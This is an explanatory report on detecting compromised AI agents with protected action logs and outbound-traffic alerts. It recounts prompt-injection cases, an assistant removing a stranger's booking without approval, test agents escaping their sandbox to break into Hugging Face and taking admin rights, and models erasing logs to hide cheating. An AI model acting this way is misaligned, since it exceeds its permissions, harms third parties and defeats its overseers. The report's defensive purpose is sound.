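# Detecting compromised AI agents with protected action logs and outbound-traffic alerts

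## AI agents, the ways they are compromised, and the two controls

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It chooses and carries out actions over many steps, often without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate cloud systems. An agent that can run commands, read data and call services can also do damage, either because an attacker has turned it against its owner or because the model pursues its task in a way the owner never wanted. Two controls help detect such behavior: a record of every action, kept in storage the agent cannot alter, and an alert when the agent sends network traffic to an unexpected place or in an unexpected amount.

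### What an agent is made of

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to open a file or send a message. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Most engineers call this software the harness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Unlike the model, the harness is ordinary code that does what its programmers wrote.

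Most of the tools are ordinary ones, such as database queries, file operations, command-line programs, web browsers and email. The harness gives the model a description of each tool. When the model produces a request in the right format, the harness carries it out and returns the result, which can change what the model does next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or fetch something. This includes harmless reads as well as payments and deletions. A tool invocation is also called a "tool call".

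Most useful tools require credentials, the secrets a program uses to prove its identity. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists API keys and access tokens for outside services, as well as one-time passwords and session tokens that an agent encounters while working. Many of these are bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who holds one can use it from any machine, for anything it permits (Ganesan, *Agent Authenticator*, 2026). Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools to agents, in which 88% of the servers required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens.

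A valid credential also doesn't show that an agent's action is authorised. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action for a particular task. A support agent with a working database key has been authenticated, but the key doesn't establish whether the agent should read ten thousand customer records to answer a question about one parcel.

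### Four ways an agent comes to act against its owner's wishes

An agent is compromised when its actions no longer serve its authorised task, whatever the cause. There are four common causes.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them. The attacker may type the instructions straight into the prompt, but more often plants them in a web page, document or email that the agent will read. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, calls these the direct and indirect forms. Prompt injection works because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, with no clear separation between the two, according to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In a 2025 case that Ganesan recounts, an attacker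 filed a malicious bug report in a public project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent that read the report had one access token for every project its user could reach, so it could open the user's private projects, and it published their contents where anyone could see them.

Attackers can also compromise an agent by poisoning a tool or software package that the agent, or the machine it runs on, already trusts. In 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of packages that programmers use to build software. According to Ganesan, those versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by running the AI command-line tools already installed there and having them search for secrets. A poisoned tool can also deliver a prompt injection, because whatever a tool returns goes back into the model's input.

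An attacker who steals an agent's credentials may not need the agent itself. He can act under its name, possibly from a distant machine, while the real agent keeps working. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026, another of Ganesan's cases, stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, a public registry of software packages, and used them to publish copies of itself inside packages that its victims maintained. Those tokens belonged to developers, but coding agents commonly use the same ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, identifies fixed, shared and poorly protected keys as the ones that get stolen.

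The last cause is the model going beyond its task, with no attacker involved. In August 2026, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class, and it found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes months past the normal limit. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The assistant found that users could cancel each other's places, and it removed a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the day after the first press report with a notice observing that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. Engineers call it specification gaming when an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the person meant.

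Not everyone would call that last agent compromised. NIST lists the same behaviour under the risks of "uncompromised models", because nobody has tampered with the model. The wider meaning of "compromised" is more practical for the person watching the agent, who first sees an action that does not belong to the task and may need days to work out the cause.

### What an action log and outbound traffic contain

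An action log is a time-ordered record of what an agent did. In Ganesan's design, each record identifies the agent, the person whose mandate it acted under, the action, its target and the outcome, which is roughly the minimum a log needs. The log also records refused actions. An entry might record that at 14:03:07 a support agent, in a session opened by a certain customer, called the email tool to send a message to a certain address, and that the mail service accepted it.

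The logged result of an action has to come from the tool, not from the agent's own report. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its session that it has booked the flight, when the test is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic calls the fuller record of a session, which also includes the model's text and reasoning, a transcript. An action log can contain much less. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that a plain list of events may show that the agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model.

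The agent must also be unable to change the log. The six agencies describe an invented case in which a malicious insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs.

Outbound traffic, also called egress, is everything that leaves the agent's environment over the network. A typical request produces it in three steps:

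- a name lookup, in which the computer asks a directory server which numerical address belongs to a name such as mail.example.com;
- a connection, in which it contacts that address and the two machines agree on encryption keys;
- an encrypted request, which carries the actual content, such as the text of an email or the rows of a table.

An observer on the network can record the lookup, the address, the time, the number of bytes in each direction, and usually the server's name, but encryption hides the content. Companies often send all such traffic through one server, an egress proxy, which can log requests, block them or raise an alert. Some proxies also decrypt and inspect the traffic. The lookup is itself outbound traffic, because it reaches an outside server whether or not a connection follows. The harness's requests to the model are also outbound traffic if another company hosts the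 model.

The log and the traffic record hold different facts about the same event. For an email, the log contains the recipient and the text, while the traffic record shows that some kilobytes went to the mail service at 2:03, as it would for a harmless email of the same size. If someone steals the agent's key and uses it from elsewhere, neither the harness nor the company's proxy records the activity, and the only record may be the one the service keeps.

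### Hash functions and digital signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. For hash functions considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to make two different records with the same hash. Anyone who kept the hash of yesterday's log can therefore check whether the log has been altered by computing the hash again today and comparing the two.

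A digital signature uses two keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the record and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. A valid signature does not show that the record is true, and once somebody else has the private key, it no longer shows who signed it.

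### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A security control is any measure that modifies risk, according to the shortest definition in NIST's glossary. Saylor Academy's *Security Frameworks* classifies controls by timing. Preventive controls act before an incident, as a lock does, detective controls act during it, as a burglar alarm does, and corrective controls act afterwards to limit the damage and restore normal operation. O'Reilly's *Understanding the Goals of Controls*, from an exam guide for security staff, classifies them by purpose, so a detective control is one that detects violations. The second definition fits action logs better, because an investigator may detect a violation by reading a log a week later. In this report, a detective control is therefore any measure that reveals a harmful action during or after it, so that someone can respond.

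Preventive controls for an agent include withholding a tool, narrowing what a credential permits, requiring a person's approval before a payment, and blocking every destination that is not on an allowlist of permitted destinations. The action log and the traffic alert are detective controls. Ending the session, cancelling the agent's keys and restoring changed data are corrective controls. One device can serve as more than one type of control. For example, an egress proxy is preventive when it refuses a connection and detective when it is set only to raise an alert.

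### A running example

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. It runs AI agents that answer customer support requests. Each agent can read the customer database and send email. A session is one customer's request from beginning to end.

| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 20,000 |
| Tool calls per session | 20 |
| Tool calls per day | 400,000 |
| Share of sessions compromised | 1 in 100,000 |
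| Compromised sessions per year | about 73 |
| Compromised sessions per year that cause serious loss unless stopped | 2 |

The company's agents run 20,000 sessions a day, or 7.3 million a year. One in 100,000 of these is compromised, which makes 73 a year, or about one every five days. Most of the 73 do little harm. For example, an agent reads a few records it doesn't need or sends a customer something irrelevant. In the two serious ones, the agent gathers the personal data of thousands of customers and emails it to a stranger. *AgentGuardian* (2026), a paper on access rules for agents, describes much the same abuse of a personal assistant, where the permissions that let it attach a summary to a meeting reminder also let it send private files to an attacker's address. The agent needs no new permissions for this. The number of calls doesn't stand out either, since compromised sessions account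 for about 1,460 of the 146 million tool calls the company's agents make each year.

In an ordinary action at this company, a customer asks where her parcel is, and the harness sends her message to the model with descriptions of the tools. After looking up the order, the model returns structured text that names the email tool, a recipient and a message. No email has been sent yet. The harness checks the text against the session's rules, much as the harness in Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* validates a database query written by the model before running it. It then adds the mail credential, which the model never needs to see, and passes the call to the email tool. At this point, which engineers call a collection point, a recorder writes the time, session, authority, tool and contents of the call to the action log. The tool looks up the mail service's name, connects through the egress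 proxy and sends its encrypted request, while the proxy separately records the destination, time and number of bytes. When the mail service replies, the recorder adds the outcome to the log, and the harness returns the reply to the model, which chooses the next step.

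## Why detection is a control in its own right

### The idea before AI agents

The case for detection is older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, gives eight design principles for secure computers, plus two from physical security that they thought applied to computers only imperfectly. One of those two is compromise recording, the idea that a mechanism that reliably records a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. For example, an army that knows the enemy has seen its plan can make a new one. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet won't stop a thief, but he will damage the cabinet getting in, and the next person to use it will notice.

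Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that compromise recording would work well on computers. A computer could record when someone last used each file, and that might reveal unauthorised use if nobody could tamper with the record and the owner received it. But a break-in to a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo any other damage, along with the records of it. Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 principles, reports that compromise recording has since become an essential part of every secure system, through event logging and auditing. The concern about tampering was still sound, and it is why an agent must have no way to alter its own action log.

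In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed searching a computer's audit records for abnormal patterns of use. She gave four reasons for wanting such a system. Most existing computers have security flaws, and finding and fixing all of them isn't feasible. Owners don't readily replace a flawed system, because it has features they want or a safer one costs too much. Building an absolutely secure system is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. And even the most secure system is vulnerable to insiders who misuse their privileges. An AI agent that follows an attacker's instructions while using its own credentials is much like such an insider.

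### The argument

Applied to agents, the argument has four premises:

- Prevention that an owner can afford lets some attacks through.
- A compromised agent uses valid credentials, so access checks can't tell it from a sound one.
- The harm usually grows with time.
- Detection can fail for different reasons than prevention does.

The conclusion is that detection lowers the expected loss even where prevention is good. A short formula shows how the premises lead there. Let *p* be the chance that an attack gets past prevention, *L* the loss if nobody notices it, *d* the chance that detection catches an attack which prevention has already missed, and *s* the share of the loss that catching it avoids. The expected loss per attack is then

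*p* × *L* × (1 − *d* × *s*)

Without detection the expected loss would be *p* × *L*, so detection saves *p* × *L* × *d* × *s*. Better prevention lowers *p* and therefore the saving, but the saving is zero only if one of the four quantities is zero. Prevention is imperfect, so *p* stays above zero. Harm grows over time, so stopping the agent early avoids part of the loss, and *s* stays above zero too. The same is true of *d* if detection fails for different reasons than prevention. Somebody has to watch what the agent does because a compromised agent still has valid credentials and passes every identity check. Whether the saving justifies the cost of detection is a separate calculation.

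### Whether prompt injection is preventable

Prompt injection is the best evidence that prevention lets some attacks through. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a database command in an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command, but a language model does not separate instructions from data in this way.

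David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He advises owners to treat it as a residual risk and to beware of any product that claims to stop it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, including the NCSC, also list prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from their underlying language model. CyberScoop noted in its coverage of their guidance that some companies admit the problem may never be solved.

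Research from 2026 mostly supports this, though some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, covers training models to give trusted instructions more weight and methods that mark outside text as untrusted. It concludes that the evidence shows a partial reduction in risk but no general solution. The studies behind that conclusion used different agents, attacks and measures of success, so they don't yield a single failure rate. In one of them, attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, but that model dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

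*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives an informal reason to expect that some attacks will always get through. An agent often has to act on claims it can't verify. Suppose a message to the invented support company says that a customer has a new email address and wants her order history sent there. If the agent can't tell whether the message comes from the customer or from an attacker who wants her data, no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The paper adds that defences are still worth having. The argument is weaker where the company can check the claim some other way, for example by writing to the old address.

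*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a mathematical proof that applies only to wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. It proves that no wrapper can be continuous (similar prompts produce similar rewrites), utility-preserving (safe prompts pass through unchanged) and complete (every resulting output is safe) all at once. Each prompt is scored by how far the model's response strays from acceptable behaviour, and a prompt is safe if it scores below a threshold *τ*. A series of safe prompts can come ever closer to a prompt that scores exactly *τ*. The wrapper leaves every prompt in the series unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the prompt at *τ* unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe because its score is not below the threshold.

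The proof assumes that prompts form a connected space, without gaps, but real text changes in discrete steps. It also doesn't cover blocklists, filters on the model's output, or human review. It therefore rules out only one kind of perfect filter, not perfect prevention in general.

An owner can always prevent more by giving the agent less power. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose material it is processing. At the support company, this would confine each session to the records of the customer who wrote in and prevent the mass theft of data. It would also stop the agent from sorting out a parcel that went to a neighbour who has his own account. The company should probably accept that limitation, but somebody then has to configure the rule correctly in every tool and keep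 it correct as the tools change. The premise says "affordable" because of this lost usefulness and extra work, since an owner could achieve complete prevention by switching the agent off.

Even very effective prevention leaves some risk. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, describes a test built afterwards to measure how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100, but did not eliminate it, and OpenAI measured the reduction itself in only one setting.

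### Valid credentials and growing harm

When an injected instruction makes a support agent read customer records, the database receives the same key as it does for a legitimate request. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which an agent gives text from an untrusted source the authority of the user. Security engineers have long called a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its privileges for them. Engineers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks the problem has no complete fix in their case.

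Agents can also misuse a valid credential without an attacker being involved. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They used a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for fetching those packages. Because the credential was valid and they did not need to exploit a vulnerability, an access check would not have blocked them.

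The premise about credentials is too strong, though. Checking each call against the agent's task can block some actions that a key alone would permit. Surapani and colleagues recommend such checks, but they name limits on what many permitted calls may add up to as one of the main unresolved gaps, and those limits would matter for an agent that reads ten thousand records one at a time. Some compromised agents also go beyond their credentials, as OpenAI's did in June when they tricked the package server into issuing administrator rights. More accurately, ordinary access checks miss a compromised agent for as long as it stays within its permissions. In *Detecting Intruders in Computer Systems*, Lunt observed that audit trails may be the only way to detect human insiders who stay within theirs.

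The harm such an agent does usually takes time to build up. Suppose that in one of the support company's serious sessions the agent copies 200 customer records a minute and emails them out as it goes. After five minutes it has leaked 1,000 records, and after an hour 12,000. The Hugging Face break-in grew less steadily, because each discovery made further ones possible. On 10 July one agent found 14 exposed user credentials and posted them where other agents could use them. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. One incident can't establish how often harm grows like this, but human attackers are also known to gain a little access and use it to gain more.

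### Why the two layers should fail for different reasons

Smith defines defence in depth as building a system with independent security layers, so that an attacker must defeat several to succeed. How much a second layer adds depends on that independence. Suppose prevention stops 90 of every 100 attacks, and detection alone would catch 80 of the same 100. If the two fail independently, detection catches eight of the ten attacks that prevention missed. If they share a weakness, those ten may all be among the 20 that detection would miss, in which case detection adds nothing even though its overall catch rate is still 80%.

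With agents, there are good reasons to expect detection to be somewhat independent of prevention. An injected instruction works through its wording, and an egress proxy that counts bytes and records destinations doesn't process that wording. Detection can also use the whole session, while a check before an action can use only what has happened so far. Mistakes in detection also do less harm. Wrongly blocking an email fails a customer, whereas a false alarm takes somebody a few minutes to review, so an owner can set alerts for ambiguous requests that no sensible policy would refuse outright.

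OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own incident. Its report calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls across prevention, detection and mitigation for each security objective. It advises organisations never to assume that any one control is fully robust, and to expect models to attack the controls themselves. The recommendation rests on one company's account of one failure, although outside advisers validated the key findings. The events are consistent with it. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the package server. An alert based on a different kind of data, unusual calls involving identities and roles, eventually led OpenAI to stop the tests, but the break-in at Hugging Face was over by then.

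### Objections

Some harm is instant and irreversible. A single email can carry a whole customer table, and once it has arrived, an alert can't bring it back. The premise that harm grows with time fails for actions like this, so they need a preventive control. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a summary of the six agencies' guidance, reports that the agencies want human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions and rank reversibility above efficiency. CyberScoop adds that the agencies want the system's designers, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval.

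Detection is still useful before and after the irreversible act. An attacker will probably have to refine his attack before it succeeds, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. Afterwards, knowing about the loss can limit further harm, as with the army's stolen plan. A company that knows a key has leaked can cancel it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of its stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it about them.

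A second difficulty is that, even if the four premises hold, a log detects nothing unless it is analysed. Lunt was already complaining that many computer systems collected audit data, much of it irrelevant to security, while most had no means of analysing it automatically. Reading every entry by hand is impractical. At ten seconds an entry, the support company's 400,000 daily tool calls would take about 1,100 hours, a full working day for 139 people. An alert must also be followed by a sound decision. On 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its research network. Staff traced the activity to the test and to the agents' message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

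So the argument holds only if a rule or person examines the log and someone can and will stop the agent. A July 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) lists alerts for anomalous behaviour and a mechanism to halt the agent alongside logging. An unread log only helps investigators reconstruct events after someone else has reported the damage.

A single failure can also defeat both layers if they are not independent. *Schneider on Security* makes this point about systems that run several copies of a server so that the others can carry on when one fails. Separate machines tend to break down independently, but an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, so the copies protect against accidents much better than against attackers. An agent's log server would have a similar weakness if it accepted the same administrator password as the agent's own machine. So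 would a monitor that was built on the same language model as the agent and read the same poisoned text, because whatever misled the agent might also mislead the monitor.

Detection can fail for different reasons than other controls, but whether it does depends on how the owner builds it. Separate credentials, separate machines and a different kind of evidence all help, and a test should confirm that they work. An owner who has done none of this can't assume that detection will still work when other controls fail, however many layers the design has.

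Deterrence is part of the usual case for monitoring, but it is a weaker reason to monitor AI agents. An agent has no job to lose, and the prospect of being caught may not change what it does. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its models' past behaviour. Models that had cheated on a task sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, so that the evaluator would think they had solved it honestly. Some models therefore responded to the checking by hiding the evidence. This doesn't settle whether checking deters cheating, since OpenAI reports no comparison between models that expected a check and models that didn't. But none of the four premises depends on deterrence, and the formula counts only the loss that detection cuts short, so the conclusion stands even if no agent is ever deterred. The evidence does add another reason to keep the log out of the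 agent's reach.

The last objection is that logging can harm the people whose words are recorded. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. At the support company, that would create a second copy of 20,000 customers' requests every day, some of them about illness or debt, and that copy would itself be worth stealing. It would also create a detailed record of the employees who approve the agents' actions. This objection accepts the premises but questions the conclusion, because the formula includes only losses from compromised agents and leaves out the harm done by monitoring.

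That harm is a strong argument against recording everything by default, but a much weaker one against detection. The time of a call, the tool, the destination and the number of bytes would be enough to reveal an agent that emails thousands of records to a stranger, without keeping the text of any customer's message. Redacting personal data can reduce the intrusion further. Recording less will make some attacks harder to explain afterwards, particularly when the owner needs to know which piece of text misled the agent.

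## Choosing what to record and where to record it

### The fields a record needs

An investigator usually starts from one odd event, such as an email to an unknown address, and traces it back to the task and text that led to it. Surapani and colleagues list questions a system should be able to answer about each tool call, including whose authority the agent used, for what task, through which chain of delegation and against which endpoint. The fields in the table record the answers to questions like these. The example values describe an email from the invented support company telling a customer where her parcel is.

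| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did the action happen, and by which clock? | 5 October 2026, 14:03:07.212 UTC, harness clock |
| Session | Which other actions belong with it? | Session 81F2, call 14 |
| Agent | Which agent acted, and which version of it? | support-agent-07, software 3.2, plus the model's name |
| Human | On whose behalf did it act? | Customer 48213, signed in on the website |
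| Task | What was it supposed to be doing? | Ticket 90417, parcel location |
| Tool and arguments | What did it try to do, and to what? | send_email; one recipient, matching the address on file; 1,840 bytes; hash of the text |
| Policy decision | Which rule allowed or refused it? | Allowed, rule MAIL-2: support agents may send email |
| Credential | Which key did it use? | Mail key no. 12 (the number, never the key itself) |
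| Result | What did the tool report back? | Mail service accepted message 7731 at 14:03:07.640 |
| Link to content | What had the model read by then? | References to the customer's message and the results of calls 1 to 13 |

If the same agent emailed thousands of customer records to a stranger, the log entry would have the same agent, tool, credential and policy rule as this one. Only the recipient, the size and perhaps the linked content would look wrong, so a log without those fields would not show the theft.

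The harness can fill in most of the fields exactly, but the link to content is less certain. The harness can record what text was in the model's input, but not which sentence led the model to act. The link is still worth recording because it can help investigators find the source of a prompt injection. If an outsider's attachment entered the input just before the agent began reading other customers' records, the investigator has strong reason to suspect the attachment, though not proof.

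A call and its result are best recorded as separate entries. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, uses one entry type for calls and another for responses, and each response includes the identifier of its call. A call without a response then shows that something stopped halfway. Separate entries also suit write-once storage, because nobody has to edit the first entry to add the result.

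Sharif distinguishes five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied by a policy, and escalated to a person or a higher authority. The competing format in Sahu (2026), *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, has only a yes-or-no field for success, so a refused action and a crashed one look the same unless the owner records the difference elsewhere in the entry.

When one agent hands work to another, the records must also link the two. In Sharif's format, an agent that splits its work into parallel paths gives each path its own session number, and the parent session's log refers to each of these sessions. An investigator can then trace a helper agent's email back to the customer whose request led to it.

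### Five places to record an action

| Collection point | What it captures | What it misses | Could a compromised agent falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Stated plans, reasons and results | Whatever the model leaves out or gets wrong | Yes, by writing something untrue |
| The harness | Every tool call the model requests, the text the model had read, and any approvals | What a program does after the harness starts it; use of stolen credentials elsewhere | Not through its text alone, but possibly if it can run commands on the same machine |
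| A tool gateway, a server between agents and their tools | Calls from every agent that uses it, with the credential and the policy decision | Local commands and files; calls that take another route; usually the reasons | Not without breaking into the gateway |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections made | The task, the customer, and the content of encrypted traffic | Usually only with administrator rights on the machine |
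| The service that receives the request | Requests as they arrive, including those a thief makes with a stolen key | Actions elsewhere, calls refused earlier, and the reasons | Only by gaining control of the service or its log |

The agent's own account can't be the only source of evidence. When an attacker or a bug takes over an agent, the code path that misbehaves also writes the trace (Figuera 2026, *Notarized Agents*). An attacker can inject an instruction to do something and leave it out of the summary. A model can also make mistakes, such as reporting a booking that the airline never received. The account still helps explain why an agent acted, and a difference between what the agent reported and what a service received is a warning sign.

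Figuera extends this objection to the harness and to any gateway that the operator runs, because he assumes that the operator may be dishonest too. That assumption is reasonable for a customer who rents an agent from another company. The support company runs its own agents, so it mainly needs to know whether an agent can reach the recorder. Its agents have a database tool and an email tool and can't run commands, which makes the harness a fairly safe place to record. The same harness is much less safe on a developer's laptop, where a coding agent can run any command the developer can.

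Elastic, a search and security software company, records events at the harness for such agents. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes how the company's security team collects events from two Anthropic products that run on employees' machines. The products report model requests, user prompts, tool results, errors, and whether a tool call was approved automatically or by the user. Each event includes the user's email address, a session identifier and a sequence number. The machines send the events to a central server. However, Claude Code exports no events until someone turns exporting on, and even then it leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default.

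With a gateway, an owner doesn't have to set up every agent separately. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product, in public preview, that logs any model or tool call passing through it, along with the identity behind the call and a status such as "denied by policy". It doesn't log calls that take another route, but an owner can largely close that gap by giving the tool credentials only to the gateway, so that those calls fail. The logged identity also needs checking, because in one of Snowflake's setup examples the agent's name comes from the agent's own configuration. An investigator should therefore trust the credential over the name.

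Operating-system records matter most for agents that run commands. The harness may log that an agent started a script, while the operating system records the files the script opened and the addresses it contacted. Figuera cites a 2026 design by Jing Zhang, *Right to History*, that records agents' actions at this level, and notes that it assumes the owner controls the hardware. An owner whose agent runs on another company's servers usually can't collect these records. They are also bulky and hard to match to a task, and they would add little for the support company.

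Two collection points are much more useful than one if the support company can match their records. It could have the harness attach an identifier to every call and the gateway log the same identifier. A call that appears only in the gateway's log would suggest that someone is using the agent's credentials outside the harness, while a call that appears only in the harness's log would have failed on the way or taken another route. The mail provider's and database's logs allow a similar check, and they remain useful if an attacker controls the harness.

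### Receipts signed by the contacted service

A service's ordinary log has two weaknesses as evidence for the agent's owner. The service may not share it, and the owner can't prove that nobody edited it. Figuera proposes that the service instead give the owner a signed receipt for each call. His protocol, Sello, also encrypts the receipts with a pair of keys, so that anyone with the owner's public key can encrypt a message but only the owner's private key can open it. It works as follows:

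1. The organisation that issues the agent's access token puts the owner's public encryption key inside the token and signs the whole token. Nobody can swap in another key without breaking the signature.
2. The agent calls a service and presents the token. The service checks the signature and takes the owner's key from the token.
3. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
4. The service writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
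5. The service encrypts the receipt for the owner, then signs it with a private key that neither the agent nor its operator has.
6. The service submits the receipt to a public log that only accepts additions. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.
7. The owner later searches the log for receipts belonging to the token, checks each proof and signature, and decrypts the contents.

An attacker who controls the agent, the harness and the gateway still can't forge a receipt, because the service holds the signing key. The attacker can avoid producing a receipt by acting without a participating service, such as by copying a file locally. A service that colludes with the attacker can sign false receipts. The log's operator can also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten will pass every check, because the protocol verifies each receipt but not whether the set is complete.

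A receipt for the parcel email would confirm that the mail service received an input with a certain hash, but the owner would need to get the input from somewhere else to know what it was. In practice, the owner can use receipts to check a harness log but not to replace it.

Receipts take little processing time or storage. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds of processing, not counting the time to send it to a real log, and each receipt was 467 bytes long. The support company's 400,000 calls a day would therefore require about three minutes of processing and 187 MB of storage.

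Getting services to cooperate is harder. Every service would have to hold and publish a signing key, read the new kind of token, and create and submit receipts for somebody else's benefit. Figuera admits that services have no inherent incentive to do this and puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Most of the rival schemes he surveys avoid the problem by signing on the operator's side, in the agent's platform or a gateway, but their records are then no longer independent of the operator. One exception is Signet, where the tool server signs its responses with its own key, although Figuera's comparison table doesn't list it as having receiver-side signing.

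An owner can get part of the benefit now. For example, the support company can ask its mail provider for access to the audit log, even though the log is unsigned. It can also have its own database record queries under an administrator account that the agent's machine has no access to.

### Current log formats

The most widely supported format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives programs a common way to report their activity. A span records one unit of work, such as a tool call, and a trace is the set of linked spans for one request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the field names for AI systems. The span for a tool call has fields for the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, and the type of any error. Fields for the arguments and result are optional, and there are none for the human, the policy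 decision or the credential. Other spans include some of the missing information. For example, documentation from the monitoring company Axiom lists agent and conversation identifiers on the spans for agent operations.

The defaults suit debugging better than investigating a theft. Unless the owner opts in to recording tool arguments, the record shows that an agent used the email tool but not who received the email. Many operators also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. If the support company kept one session in ten, it would have records of about 7 of its 73 compromised sessions a year. A security log needs to cover every session and include the arguments, at least in reduced form.

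The conventions still have the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, which the software company TrueFoundry describes as still evolving. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, a practitioner's post from 8 October, warns that an update can rename a field and make a dashboard silently lose part of its data. An alert rule that depends on the old name could also silently stop working. Fngi recommends converting field names to a fixed set on export and regularly checking that the expected data still arrives.

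Software companies are adopting the format anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. Support for other agent software may come more slowly. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) says that adding the conventions to each new framework takes substantial engineering time, and describes a test of whether AI agents can do much of the work under engineers' review.

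Sharif's and Sahu's formats are Internet-Drafts, documents that individuals submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is valid for at most six months and has no official standing. Sharif's draft is dated 29 March 2026, with an expiry date of 29 September. It has eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's version and the outcome, but none for the person the agent acts for. It can record that the agent used a bearer token, but has no field to identify the token. Sahu's draft is from August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027. It has an optional field for the user and a free-form field that could hold everything else. Sahu reports that commercial Mac software already uses the format, and lists seven other drafts for similar records.

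It makes sense for an owner to use OpenTelemetry's names where they exist, add documented fields for the human, task, policy decision and credential, and put a version number in every record. With this many competing drafts, building a system around any one of them would be unwise.

### Secrets, personal data and reasoning text

The log should never contain an access key. The key's ID number is enough to show which key an agent used and which one to cancel, so an investigator loses almost nothing. Secrets also turn up in unexpected places, such as a one-time code in a customer's email or a password in a file the agent opens. Filters can remove text that looks like a key, but they will miss some secrets, which is a good reason to keep free text out of the main log.

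The Sharif and Sahu drafts both advise keeping personal data out of the log. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and allows only their hashes. Anyone who needs the originals must keep them in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by record number. Sahu recommends recording identifiers, counts and decisions instead of message bodies, because receipts may last for years and be sent to outside auditors. OpenTelemetry likewise recommends storing sensitive content externally in live systems.

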